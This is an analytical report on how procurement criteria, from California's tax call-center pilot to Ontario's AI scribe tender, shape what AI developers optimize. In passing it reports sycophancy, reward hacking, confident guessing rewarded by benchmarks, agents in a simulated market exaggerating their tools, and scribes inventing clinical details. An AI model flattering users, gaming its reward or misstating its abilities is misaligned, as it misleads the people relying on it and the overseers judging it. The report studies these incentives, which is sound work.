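# How buyers' procurement criteria affect what AI developers optimize

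## How a buyer's criteria could reach a model's training

Procurement is the process by which an organization decides what it needs, compares offers and signs a contract. Companies and governments now buy artificial intelligence (AI) this way, often as tools that run on a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of writing to produce text. The procurement criteria they use to compare or exclude these tools before purchase include price, speed, staff time saved, user satisfaction, accuracy and security. Sellers pay attention to what buyers reward, but it is less clear whether buyers' criteria affect how developers train the model, and whether safety and honesty suffer when buyers reward other things.

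### One purchase, from need to contract

The California Department of Tax and Fee Administration runs more than 40 tax and fee programs. Its call center answered over 660,000 calls in 2022–23, according to the State of California's *Call center productivity project*. Agents had to search many guides and manuals for an answer, and some callers hung up before they got one.

In early 2024 the department asked vendors for help. A buyer normally does this with a request for proposals (RFP), a document in which it states its needs and how it will judge offers. California used a looser variant, the Request for Innovative Ideas, which describes a problem and leaves the solution to the vendors. The request still had firm requirements. Any tool had to handle voice calls, live chats and other messages, according to the news site CalMatters.

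The state chose two vendors, SymSoft Solutions and Ignyte Group, to run a pilot and paid them $1 each. The California Department of Tax and Fee Administration's *Agreement 2023-4207* (2024) required SymSoft's tool to produce results that were at least 95 percent accurate and to respond faster than agents did without it. For data security, it also required encryption, a link to the state's monitoring system and a method for detecting vulnerabilities. Up to 50 staff would use the tool for 15 working days while SymSoft logged the length of queries and calls, the number of failed results and the number of calls that resolved the question. The agreement gives no method for deciding whether a result is accurate.

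It is unclear how the tool performed against the 95 percent figure. *Experts Urge Caution as State Tax Agencies Deploy Generative AI* (Hollingsworth, 2025) cites a department document showing that accuracy fell by 6 percent in the first phase of testing and rose by 4 percent in the second, but these changes don't show how accurate the tool was. Agents who tested it worried about how newer colleagues would notice wrong or incomplete answers. The department chose SymSoft for a 12-month contract worth $444,600 and put the tool into use in August 2025. An initial analysis found that it saved 1.5 percent of agents' time on calls. Government Technology's *In California, an AI Assistant Is Helping Collect Taxes* reports the department's estimate that this could let the center answer over 10,000 more calls a year.

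SymSoft Solutions did not train the language model behind its product. The tool runs on Anthropic's model Claude (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom deploys first-in-the-nation GenAI technologies*, 2025), and SymSoft gets Claude through Amazon's cloud. The state wrote its 95 percent figure into a contract with SymSoft, but Anthropic, which decided how to train Claude, was not a party to that contract.

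### How buyers choose

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, divides federal contracting into stages before, during and after the award. In the first stage, the buyer defines its requirements and writes the request for proposals. The Open Contracting Partnership, a nonprofit that advises public buyers, recommends that they describe an outcome at this stage instead of listing features. Its *Best practices in AI procurement* (2026) gives the example of asking for a 40 percent cut in documentation time. Vendors are then free to look for the best method, but they may choose one the buyer would dislike if it knew of it.

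Several people usually help set the criteria. In the Open Contracting Partnership's *Your role as a procurement officer*, procurement staff have the most say over how to evaluate offers, and they advise the project and technology teams on what to evaluate. A lack of technical experts can make the criteria harder to write. Officials at the US Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that they struggled for this reason to write effective evaluation factors for one AI purchase.

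An offer that fails a mandatory criterion is rejected. Weighted scoring gives each criterion a maximum number of points and ranks or admits vendors by their total. Public buyers of AI tools, including Ontario, have used this method. Many buyers combine the two by setting a minimum score on a criterion and rejecting any offer that falls below it, whatever its total. The UK Parliament's *Procurement Act 2023* requires public bodies to indicate the relative importance of their criteria and to say whether failing one would disqualify an offer. The UK Government's official training manual, *Module 7* (2024), gives an example in which the technical solution carries 40 to 60 percent of the weight and innovation 5 to 8 percent.

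The way a buyer scores its criteria can decide which tool wins. Suppose a hypothetical buyer gives up to 50 points for price, 40 for time saved and 10 for accuracy. Tool A earns 50, 40 and 2, a total of 92. Tool B earns 45, 34 and 10, a total of 89, so it loses despite being more accurate. Requiring at least 5 points on accuracy would reverse the result. But if the buyer uses accuracy only as a minimum threshold and gives no points for it, a vendor that has passed gains nothing by improving accuracy further. California's 95 percent was a threshold of this kind, so 96 percent and 99 percent count the same under that condition alone.

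A pilot lets a buyer check a vendor's claims on the buyer's own work. The US military program Maven, which analyzes satellite and aerial imagery, gave small contracts to several AI vendors before it committed to larger contracts. Whatever a buyer measures in a pilot can act as a criterion, even if it wasn't in the request for proposals.

### Who sells the tool

Sometimes the vendor is the company that trained the model. Anthropic, for example, offers Claude to every California state agency at a 50 percent discount per seat, according to the Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom announces a first-of-its-kind partnership* (2026). A buyer may also go through a reseller. The California Department of Technology tells departments that they can buy AI models through their existing cloud contracts, and that a cloud provider may offer other companies' models as well as its own. Other vendors build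 a product on a model they did not train, as SymSoft did. When California began five AI pilots in 2024, the vendors used technology from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others, according to the California Government Operations Agency's *California signs partnerships to utilize GenAI* (2024).

Buying through a third party affects how much a buyer can demand. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, a memorandum from the White House budget office, Vought (2025) told US agencies that when they buy this way, getting information about the model or changes to it depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate. Without the developer's help, a vendor can still filter the model's output and write a system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's question. It may also be able to fine-tune a copy of the model,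 which means training it a little further on a narrow set of examples. Fine-tuning changes the copy that the vendor's customers use, but not the developer's next model.

### How a developer trains a model

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model predicts the next piece of a word in a stretch of text. The training program then adjusts billions of internal numbers to make the piece that actually came next more probable, and repeats this across an enormous body of text. OpenAI names public material on the internet and data from partnerships among its sources in *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*. The resulting model continues text well but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions.

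Developers fix this partly with examples of good answers and partly with human ratings. People see two answers to the same request and pick the one they prefer. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. A common version gives each answer a score *r* and sets the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B at 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))), so equal scores mean an even chance. In reinforcement learning, the main model then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training uses the scores as the reward signal to make high-scoring answers more likely. If raters tend to prefer confident or flattering answers, the reward model will learn to give those answers higher scores.

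On some tasks, a computer can check the answer, such as whether a program passes its tests or a sum is correct, so the developer doesn't need a rater. Reinforcement learning on these tasks works the same way, except that the check replaces the reward model, and it rewards only what the check covers.

Before release, developers test the model's abilities and look for harmful behavior. If the results are poor, they can train the model further or delay its release. A buyer's criteria could affect the instructions to raters, the choice of checkable tasks, or the tests a model must pass.

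### The chain, link by link

For a buyer's criterion to change a model, it has to change which vendor wins the contract, and the win has to bring revenue to the developer. That revenue has to give the developer a reason to adopt a new internal target, and the target has to change training in a way that changes what the model does.

Score sheets would provide evidence for the first step in this chain, the effect of a buyer's criteria on which vendor wins. Anyone who has a score sheet can recompute the totals with a different weight and see whether the winner changes. A criterion that every offer satisfies doesn't affect the result, and some purchases have no criteria for AI. GAO describes a maintenance-tracking system for which the General Services Administration, the US government's central purchasing agency, had set no AI requirement; the vendor added a chatbot on its own initiative. In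 another case, the federal disaster agency used an existing contract to save time but then found it could not make the vendor test the tool after the award.

Next, the money has to reach the developer. SymSoft's contract was worth $444,600, and Anthropic could receive only part of that. If the losing product had also run on Claude, the department's choice would have moved money between two vendors but little or none between developers. One call center is too small to influence a company that trains frontier models. Many buyers with the same criterion might, as might a very large buyer such as the US Defense Department, which in July 2025 signed agreements with four leading AI companies, each worth up to $200 million.

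A lost sale affects a model's training only if the developer learns why it lost and concludes that the remedy is a different model. Often a cheaper remedy is enough. The developer can offer a discount to a buyer that cares about price, or add a contract term for one that cares about privacy. For example, OpenAI promises not to train on business customers' data by default, which affects training only by keeping some data out of it. Good evidence that a criterion became a training target (a measure the developer tries to raise by changing the model's training) would be internal documents, or a public account in which the developer names customers' demands as its reason.

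Engineers may reach a target without retraining the model. SymSoft's tool identifies the caller's question, searches the department's reference material, and then has Claude write a response. Better search could raise accuracy without changing Claude, and the pilot agreement required a model that was already trained. Showing that training changed therefore requires direct evidence, such as new training data, new tasks, or a new reward signal.

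The last step is the effect of training on the model's behavior. The cleanest way to test this is to train two copies of a model that differ only in the reward signal and compare them on questions that neither was trained on. Outsiders can usually only compare an old release with a new one, and the two differ in many ways at once. Training can also raise the score on the developer's own test while changing little elsewhere, or while damaging something nobody measured, which could include safety or honesty.

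Developers have reasons unrelated to RFPs to make models accurate, fast and cheap, because consumers and programmers want that too. If accuracy improves after institutional buyers ask for it, that is therefore weak evidence that they caused the improvement. A response to a demand that only institutional buyers make would be stronger evidence, particularly if the demand arose suddenly and only the developers that sell to those buyers responded.

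### Selection effects and training effects

A selection effect occurs when criteria change which existing product a buyer gets. When the department picked SymSoft over Ignyte, its agents began reading answers from SymSoft's product, but no model had to change. A training effect occurs when criteria change how a developer trains its next model, which requires every link in the chain.

Selection effects are much easier to show, and they matter. If thousands of offices buy the tool that scores best on speed, the public will deal with fast tools more often, whatever their other qualities. Over several years, the developers of those tools may also have more money for training than their rivals. Their methods would then spread through the market even though no developer had changed its training targets. A score sheet that gives few points to accuracy is therefore evidence about which tools buyers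 are likely to end up with, but on its own it is not evidence that a developer has trained a model to be less accurate.

### Honesty, accuracy, sycophancy and safety

Accuracy is the share of a tool's answers that are correct. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Tips for evaluating AI proposals* warns buyers not to confuse it with precision or recall. In a search of tax manuals, precision is the share of retrieved passages that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant passages that the search retrieved.

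Honesty means asserting only what the model has grounds to believe, and saying when it does not know. A model can be accurate on most questions and dishonest on the rest, if it answers those with a confident guess. A buyer's criterion can encourage this. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and zero for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, guessing raises the expected score whenever the guess has any chance of being right. If a wrong answer instead loses *c* points, guessing raises the expected score only when the probability of being right is greater than *c* / (1 + *c*). With a penalty of three points, the model should answer only when it is more than 75 percent sure. A buyer that counts only correct answers has set the penalty at zero. In California, a wrong guess could cost the caller money, because the department's agents pass on the tool's answers by voice,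 and Hollingsworth reports that the department excuses taxpayers who relied on its bad advice only if the advice was in writing.

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or sound advice. A tool is sycophantic if it contradicts the manual to agree with a shopkeeper who insists that a sale is tax-free. Safety means avoiding serious harm from a model's outputs or actions. Buyers often use the word for data security and privacy, which concern who can read or take the records, but a tool can encrypt every record and still give dangerous advice. In the federal memorandum, Vought lists honesty and accuracy separately among the properties for which an agency may ask to see test scores. California's acceptance criteria covered accuracy, speed and data security, but not what the tool should do when it had no good answer.

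### Why a thumbs-up is not a procurement criterion

Many consumer chatbots put a thumbs-up button under each answer. The person who clicks it has just read that answer and is rating it alone. A developer can use the click directly in a reward signal, with no vendor, contract or sales figure in between. This can have bad results. For example, OpenAI withdrew an April 2025 update to GPT-4o because it flattered users.

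A procurement criterion applies to a whole product before purchase, and the people who set it may never use the tool. The criterion therefore has to pass through every step between the buyer and the model's training. The buyer's data usually doesn't provide a more direct route. OpenAI does not train on business customers' inputs and outputs unless they agree to it, and California's pilot agreement barred any use of the state's data outside the pilot.

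Buyers' scores and consumers' clicks can reward the same behavior. If a buyer scores user satisfaction in a pilot, and staff are more satisfied with a tool that agrees with them, that tool gains points much as an agreeable answer gains clicks. Research on consumer ratings can therefore show what happens once a developer trains on approval, but it can't show whether a buyer's score sheet ever leads a developer to do so.

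## Economic theory: what happens to qualities that buyers do not measure

A buyer's score sheet covers only some of a product's qualities. California's criteria, for example, left out what its tax tool should do when it had no good answer. Economists have studied for decades how sellers treat the qualities that a buyer leaves out. Most of this work concerns employees, used cars and repair shops, but the arguments also apply to AI developers. They don't all lead to the same conclusion.

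### When work on one quality affects another

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies workers who have several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. One of its examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill the basic skills on the test. The paper shows that this fear can be justified. Under some conditions, an employer does better to pay a fixed salary than to reward the part of the work it can measure.

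Their full model includes a worker who dislikes risk and measurements that contain errors. A simpler version without either is enough to show how a developer might respond to buyers. Suppose a developer puts effort e₁ into a quality that buyers measure, such as speed, and effort e₂ into honesty. Each unit of effort on speed earns the developer w₁, and each unit on honesty earns w₂, which is small because few buyers check honesty. The two efforts together cost ½(e₁² + e₂²) + k·e₁·e₂, so each extra unit costs more than the last.

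The number *k*, which lies between −1 and 1, describes how work on one quality changes the cost of work on the other. If *k* is positive, the two efforts compete, perhaps for the same engineers. If *k* is negative, they help each other. The developer chooses the efforts that maximize its profit:

w₁·e₁ + w₂·e₂ − ½(e₁² + e₂²) − k·e₁·e₂

At the best choice, one more unit of either effort earns exactly what it costs. This gives two equations:

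w₁ = e₁ + k·e₂

w₂ = e₂ + k·e₁

The first equation means that e₁ = w₁ − k·e₂. Putting this into the second and solving for e₂ gives the effort on honesty:

e₂ = (w₂ − k·w₁) / (1 − k²)

The table shows the results when w₁ is 1 and w₂ is 0.1. The last column shows what happens to honesty if buyers then double the reward for speed.

| *k* | Effort on speed | Effort on honesty | Effort on honesty if w₁ doubles |
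|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.47 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At *k* = 0.5 the formula gives an effort on honesty of −0.53, but effort can't be negative, so the developer does no work on honesty. At *k* = −0.5 it does eight times as much as it would if the two efforts were unrelated, and paying more for speed increases honesty further. The buyers and their rewards are the same in every row, so the sign of *k* determines whether rewarding speed reduces work on honesty.

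When the efforts compete, a buyer who wants honesty can raise the reward for it, but at *k* = 0.5 any reward below 0.5 has no effect. The buyer can also lower the reward for speed. Once w₁ drops below 0.2, the developer starts to work on honesty even if the reward for honesty stays at 0.1. Holmstrom and Milgrom use the benefit of lowering the reward for speed to explain why home renovation contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common. A homeowner can't easily measure care and attention to detail, and a contractor with a bonus for speed would neglect them. Commercial construction contracts often reward timely completion because those buyers can specify and monitor quality. By the same logic, an AI buyer can safely give many points to speed if it can also check the answers.

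When buyers do not measure honesty, a developer's work on the qualities they do measure could either reduce or improve it. Engineers and computing time are limited, so work on those qualities can leave less of both for honesty. A tool that admits it has no answer also sends the employee back to the manuals, which reduces the time saved. But a developer that collects verified facts to improve accuracy can use the same facts to train a model not to make unfounded claims.

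The sign may also differ between kinds of safety. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety tests for AI agents, cites a study of 12 models in which four such tests agreed poorly with one another. The audit's own largest adjusted correlation, 0.72 across 19 models, was between two measures of compliance with harmful requests. If safety is several separate properties, work on speed or accuracy could help one of them and hurt another. These correlations are across finished models, so they don't measure *k*, which concerns the developer's costs.

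Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the same theory to training, treating the developer as the employer, the AI model as the worker, and the reward signal as pay. They prove that a model puts too little effort into any quality the evaluation leaves out. A quality that the evaluation includes but rewards too weakly can also suffer. They explain sycophancy as the reverse case. The reward signal gives too much weight to satisfaction when raters struggle to tell a correct but unwelcome answer from a wrong but pleasing one.

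That example concerns people who rate answers, not buyers' score sheets. The proof also assumes that the model has a fixed budget of effort, so work on one quality always takes effort from another. It therefore can't show whether the qualities compete for effort.

### Why an accuracy score can pay for guessing

Accuracy seems more likely than speed to go along with honesty, since accuracy and honesty both depend on getting facts right. But a test that scores a wrong answer no lower than "I don't know" rewards guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this incentive helps explain why language models still confidently state falsehoods.

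A penalty of *c* points for each wrong answer weakens the incentive to guess. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, answering scores p − (1 − p)·c points on average, which is above zero only when *p* exceeds the threshold c/(1 + c) given earlier.

Suppose a model can answer 60 questions on a 100-question test and has a 20 percent chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. If it guesses, it should get 8 more right and 32 wrong. Without a penalty for wrong answers, it scores 68, while an otherwise identical model that answers "I don't know" to those 40 scores 60. If each wrong answer loses a point, the guessing model's score falls to 60 + 8 − 32 = 36, and the other model still scores 60. In this example, any penalty above 0.25 points per wrong answer would make guessing lower the expected score.

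A minimum threshold can lead a buyer to reject the more honest product. If the buyer required 65 percent accuracy and set no penalty, it would accept the model that gives 32 wrong answers and reject the one that gives none.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests of language models and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. These are research benchmarks and don't show how buyers write tenders, but a buyer that compares vendors by their scores on such tests gives developers the same incentive to build models that guess. The incentive remains even if the model can search a set of documents, because guessing still raises its expected score whenever the search fails to find the answer.

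Adding a separate test for false claims may not help much either. Kalai and colleagues argue that the many tests that reward guessing can outweigh it, and they propose penalizing wrong answers in the main tests and stating the penalty in the instructions. A buyer could likewise deduct points for wrong answers within its accuracy score, since a model that guesses could still come out ahead if honesty were only a small separate score.

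The penalty works as intended only if a model can estimate its own chance of being right. A model that puts the chance at 60 percent when it is really 20 percent will guess even when a wrong answer loses a full point. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that models systematically overestimate how often they are correct, and that the people who rate answers for training often prefer confident ones. A buyer's test can reveal this overconfidence, but the developer may have to change the training to correct it.

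### Flaws that buyers can and cannot see

In the calculation above, the buyer chose not to reward honesty. Often buyers would like to reward it but can't tell which product is honest. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed how this lack of information can ruin a market, using used cars as an example. Only the owner knows whether a car is a "lemon", meaning a bad car.

In Akerlof's example, car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. A car of quality *x* is worth *x* to its owner and 1.5 times *x* to a buyer, so there is always a price at which both would gain from a sale. But since buyers can't tell the cars apart, all cars must sell at one price. If that price is 1, only owners of cars with quality below 1 will sell. The average quality on offer is then 0.5, which is worth only 0.75 to a buyer, so buyers refuse to pay 1. At a lower price, more owners of good cars decline to sell,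 and the average car on offer is still worth only three-quarters of the price to a buyer, so no cars are sold.

A buyer of AI tools could face a milder version. Suppose an honest tool is worth $120,000 a year to a department and a less honest one is worth $80,000. The two look the same in a pilot, and half of the tools on offer are of each kind. The department will pay no more than $100,000 for either. If the honest tool costs $105,000 to supply, its vendor can't make a profit, even though the department would pay $110,000 if it could tell which tool was honest.

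The vendor can't solve this just by saying that its tool is honest, because its rivals can say the same about theirs. *Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) found that, in a simulated market, AI agents told only to win more customers exaggerated what their tools could do.

Businesses and governments still buy many AI tools, so this market has not collapsed as the used-car market does in Akerlof's theory. Buyers can see many of the qualities they care about, and they know the main developers by name. The more realistic concern is that quality falls only where buyers can't see it. Someone selling a used car can't change how well the factory built it, but an AI developer decides how much to spend on making its models honest and can save that money if buyers won't notice.

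How long a flaw stays hidden matters as well. Economists call clothes a search good, because buyers can inspect them before paying, and wine an experience good, because buyers learn its quality by drinking it. With a credence good, buyers may be unable to judge the quality even after use. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) gives car repairs as an example. A driver can tell that the car now works but not whether it needed a new engine or only a small adjustment.

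An AI tool has qualities of all these kinds. A buyer can compare prices before signing and measure speed in a pilot. Its staff will notice if the tool crashes or cites a tax form that doesn't exist. But if the tool confidently gives a caller the wrong tax rate, neither the agent nor the caller may ever find out. Sycophancy can also be hard to spot, because a user may take agreement as confirmation. Even the bill can be hard to check. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) treats paid access to language models as a credence good and warns that smaller providers, with less reputation to lose, have a significant incentive to exploit buyers' inability to check.

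A buyer can find some hidden flaws by paying experts to check a random sample of answers. If 5 percent of answers are wrong, a sample of 60 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one error. Finding rare but serious harms takes a much larger sample. If one answer in 10,000 is dangerous, the buyer would need to check about 30,000 answers to have the same chance of seeing one. Buyers can therefore score ordinary accuracy more easily than safety.

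### When one buyer is large enough

Suppose a buyer can measure honesty and is willing to pay for it. Whether that buyer can change a model sold to everyone depends on how much the developer would gain from the contract and how other customers would react.

Suppose that training and testing a more honest model would cost a developer $20 million, and that half of any extra revenue is profit. The developer needs $40 million in extra revenue to break even. One buyer spending $10 million wouldn't justify the change, but five would. Only revenue that the developer would otherwise lose counts, so the buyers' criterion gives it no reason to act if it would win their contracts anyway.

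Other customers can easily outweigh these buyers. Suppose the other customers spend $5 billion a year and would spend 1 percent less on an honest model because some of them prefer a more agreeable one. The developer would lose $50 million and would now need $90 million from the buyers who demand honesty, which is more than five or even eight of them would bring. If the other customers instead spent 1 percent more because they liked the honest model, the change would pay for itself even without the buyers who demand honesty.

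The developer may also be able to fine-tune a separate version for less than it would cost to change the main model. If the separate version costs $1 million, a single $10 million contract justifies it, because the contract brings in $5 million of profit. That buyer gets the behavior it wants while other customers keep the old model. Five buyers could share the separate version, which would still be far cheaper than changing the main one. A large buyer is therefore most likely to get the developer to change the general model when a separate version would be expensive or work poorly, or when other customers want the same thing.

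Many small buyers could have the same influence as a large one if they acted together. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) explains why they may not. In Tsoy's model, one developer supplies several competing firms, which bear the cost of safety accidents such as unqualified legal advice from a chatbot. The developer first decides how much to invest in safety, then negotiates a price with each firm separately. Every firm benefits from a safer AI model, but the developer captures only part of that benefit.

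If ten firms would each gain $3 million from a $20 million change to a model, the change is worth making. But if the developer can capture only half of each firm's gain, it would collect $15 million, so it leaves the model as it is. The firms would be better off paying for the change jointly, but they cannot arrange this when each negotiates separately. Public agencies that buy through one central agreement may be better able to share the cost.

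Tsoy's model assumes that extra safety never makes the AI less useful, and it leaves out catastrophic risks. The firms in the model pay for safety only to avoid accidents that cost them money, so they would have no reason to pay to fix a flaw that nobody discovers.

### Reputation, liability and certification

Akerlof pointed out that sellers and governments have found ways to limit the lemons problem. A brand name, for example, lets a disappointed customer punish the seller by not buying again. This gives a developer a reason to be honest even when a single contract doesn't reward it.

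The threat of losing a customer's future business depends on the customer noticing the neglect. Suppose a developer can save $2 million by neglecting honesty, but would lose $5 million in future profit if the customer found out. If discovery is certain, neglect costs the developer $3 million overall. If the chance of discovery is only 20 percent, the expected loss is $1 million, so neglect is profitable. In this example, the developer has a financial reason to maintain honesty only when the chance of discovery is above 40 percent. The threat should therefore work well against slow or broken tools and poorly against confident errors that nobody checks. It would be stronger if a scandal could turn away many customers at once.

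*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) tested several of these protections in an experiment where 936 people played either sellers or buyers over 16 rounds. Each buyer needed either a cheap or an expensive treatment, but only the seller knew which. With no protections, sellers gave the cheap treatment to 53 percent of the buyers who needed the expensive one, and the market achieved 18 percent of the possible gains from trade.

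Requiring sellers to provide a treatment good enough to solve the buyer's problem (liability) raised this figure to 84 percent. Letting buyers verify which treatment they had received left it at 16 percent. The second result was surprising because, under the standard theory set out by Dulleck and Kerschbamer, either protection should have been enough. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) also reports little benefit from verification when language models play the buyers and sellers.

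Reputation did little for efficiency in the human experiment. When buyers could recognize sellers they had dealt with before, trade in the market without other protections rose from 45 to 63 percent of possible transactions, but many buyers still got inadequate treatment. Competition lowered prices and increased trade but did not reliably solve this problem. Dulleck and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Huck, Lünser and Tyran in which reputation did improve efficiency for experience goods, whose quality buyers learn after purchase. This difference fits the idea that reputation protects visible qualities better than hidden ones.

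The experiment may understate the effect of reputation on a large developer, which has a public name and no fixed last round. It may also overstate the effect of liability, because its rules made it impossible for sellers to break their obligation, whereas a real buyer has to discover the failure and prove who caused it. The participants also learned whether their treatment had worked, but a taxpayer who never discovers a wrong answer can't complain about it. When a vendor has built its tool on another company's model, the buyer may have a claim against only the vendor. In Tsoy's model, the vendor's liability can still help, because a vendor that faces larger fines for accidents will pay the developer more for a safer model.

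Certification can help where individual buyers lack the means to test. One independent body could check 30,000 answers and share the result, so that each buyer doesn't have to repeat the work. Akerlof gives licenses for doctors and lawyers as examples. He also notes, in discussing schools, that certification has value only if employers find the certifier credible. The same would apply to a vendor that certifies its own product.

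A certificate also creates a new measured quality, so the problem that Holmstrom and Milgrom described recurs, and the developer may neglect whatever the certificate doesn't cover. A pass-or-fail certificate has the same weakness as a minimum threshold. Wang and Huang argue that the gaps in coverage will widen as models use more tools, because the tools can interact and each interaction needs testing. Going from ten tools to twenty raises the number of pairs from 45 to 190.

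Economists disagree about whether a weak minimum standard could do harm. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a general-purpose developer that invests first and a specialist company that then adapts the technology. In this model, a weak standard can make the final product less safe. Tsoy found no such effect in a model with several competing firms and different assumptions about costs. Both models concern regulation, but a buyer's minimum threshold has a similar form, so a weak threshold may not be better than none.

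### What the theory predicts

These arguments give several predictions that evidence about AI buyers and developers can test:

- If buyers give honesty few points, or treat it as a box to tick, vendors that improve it should rarely win more contracts as a result.
- If developers train two copies of a model and reward one more strongly for approval or sales, that copy should become less honest if the efforts compete. If the efforts help each other, it should become more honest.
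- Models trained with a penalty for wrong answers should admit ignorance more often than models trained without one, even if this lowers the share of questions they answer correctly.
- Developers should fix flaws that users notice, such as slow responses, sooner than confident errors that users miss. Independent tests of those errors should change developers' behavior more than requests for self-attestation.
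- When a large buyer changes its rules, developers should usually respond first with a filter, a separate version or a contract term. They should change the general model mainly when many buyers make the same demand or other customers also prefer the result.

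## Tender documents: what scoring sheets reward

Economic theory suggests that sellers will neglect a quality that earns them few points. Tender documents are the best place to check whether buyers actually give few points to accuracy or honesty. The fullest example comes from Ontario, where the province's auditor published the maximum points for each criterion and the approved vendors' average scores.

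### Ontario's tender for AI scribes

An AI scribe records a medical appointment, transcribes it and writes a clinical note for the doctor to check. Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, requested bids to create a list of approved scribes that doctors, nurse practitioners and therapists could buy. It consulted the Ministry of Health and two health organizations, Ontario Health and OntarioMD, on the request. The list took effect in April 2025 for three years, according to Supply Ontario's *Tender-20123*. Clinicians can also buy scribes that aren't on it.

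The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes a two-stage process for approving vendors. Vendors first stated whether they met a set of mandatory requirements, such as security controls and comprehensive notes. Evaluators then scored those that said yes out of 530 points. A vendor needed 371 points (70 percent) to join the list of approved vendors. The audit covers the 20 vendors the province had approved at the time.

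| Criterion | Maximum points | Average of the 20 approved vendors | Points the average vendor missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic presence in Ontario | 159 | 136 | 23 |
| Data privacy and legal controls | 120 | 83 | 37 |
| System security controls | 63 | 45 | 18 |
| Contract negotiation | 53 | 47 | 6 |
| Clinical format | 47 | 43 | 4 |
| Business (interface, training, pricing) | 28 | 23 | 5 |
| Accuracy of medical notes | 20 | 12 | 8 |
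| Outside audit of security (SOC 2 Type 2 report) | 20 | 7 | 13 |
| Bias controls | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Threat and privacy assessments | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Total | 530 | 405 | 125 |

Accuracy was worth 20 points and was the only criterion that involved reading any notes. Domestic presence was worth almost eight times as much. It covered local partnerships, experience in the province, ownership and the location of the vendor's headquarters. Contract negotiation was worth 53 points, and a vendor could earn all of them by accepting Supply Ontario's standard contract without changes. A few of the points for clinical format also concerned accuracy, since evaluators asked whether the vendor monitored and improved the reliability of its notes.

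### What a vendor could afford to get wrong

A vendor that scored zero on accuracy, bias and all three security items could still have finished with 407 points (530 − 20 − 10 − 93) by getting full marks on everything else. That is 36 more than it needed and 2 more than the average approved vendor scored.

Any real vendor is unlikely to have looked like this. Losing all its points on those items would have cut the average vendor's total from 405 to 332, a failing score. But it could have lost all 12 of its accuracy points and still passed comfortably with 393.

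Domestic presence was much harder to do without. It carried 159 of the 530 points, so a vendor that scored zero on it would have needed all 371 remaining points. A vendor that matched the average on everything else would have had 269 points and needed at least 102 of the 159.

As the last column of the table shows, the average vendor could have gained 23 points by perfecting its domestic presence but only 8 by perfecting the accuracy of its notes. It could have gained 6 points, without any engineering work, by withdrawing the contract changes it had requested. Extra points didn't help a vendor that was already sure of passing, so these differences matter mainly for vendors near the pass mark or unsure how evaluators would score them. In the multitask model, such a vendor has little reason to work on accuracy unless that work also helps with something that earns more points.

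Supply Ontario set no minimum score for any single criterion in the second stage. If it had required 14 out of 20 on accuracy, a vendor with the average score of 12 would have failed despite its total of 405, however many local partnerships it had. At least three of the 20 approved vendors must have scored below 14, because if 18 had reached it, the average would have been at least 12.6.

Changing the weights would have had a different effect from setting a minimum threshold. If accuracy had carried 159 points and domestic presence 20, the average vendor, earning the same share of each as before, would have scored about 95 on accuracy and 17 on domestic presence, for a total of 369.5, just below the pass mark. It could then have passed by gaining 2 points anywhere on the sheet, whereas a minimum threshold would have forced it to improve its notes. The published averages don't show which vendors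 would have dropped out in either case.

### Two recordings and a signed statement

To score accuracy, Supply Ontario gave every vendor the same two simulated recordings of a conversation between a clinician and a patient. Medical professionals from OntarioMD and Ontario Health then read the AI scribes' notes. According to the Auditor General of Ontario, all 20 approved systems made at least one kind of error. Nine added information that was not in the recordings. Some of their notes included a referral for therapy or an order for blood tests that nobody had mentioned, and others reported "no masses found" when the recording didn't mention masses. Twelve systems recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two notes, including six that did so in both.

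These vendors nevertheless averaged 12 points out of 20. The audit doesn't explain how evaluators turned errors into points, but at least one of the twelve vendors that recorded the wrong drug must have scored above zero. If all twelve had scored zero, the average could not have been higher than 8.

Two recordings are also too few to show whether a scribe is reliable. A system that includes fabricated information in one note out of five has a 64 percent chance of producing two notes without any. Evaluators would have needed 14 recordings for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one fabrication.

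The vendors produced their notes offline and unobserved, then submitted them with a signed statement that the notes were unedited. The Auditor General warned that a vendor could have altered its notes or processed a recording several times. A vendor that processed a recording several times and submitted the best result could still truthfully say that it hadn't edited the note. A system that gets half of its notes wrong has a 97 percent chance of producing at least one good note in five attempts. There is no evidence that any vendor did this, and the errors in the notes suggest that most vendors put little effort into them.

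Canada Health Infoway used live demonstrations when it offered funded AI scribe licenses to up to 10,000 clinicians across the country, according to the C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026), a summary of a meeting on AI in Canadian health care. An outside advisory group set the program's requirements and helped test the vendors. A participant at the meeting noted that AI scribes generally fall outside Canada's rules for medical devices. This makes a buyer's own tests more important, because a regulator may not have done any.

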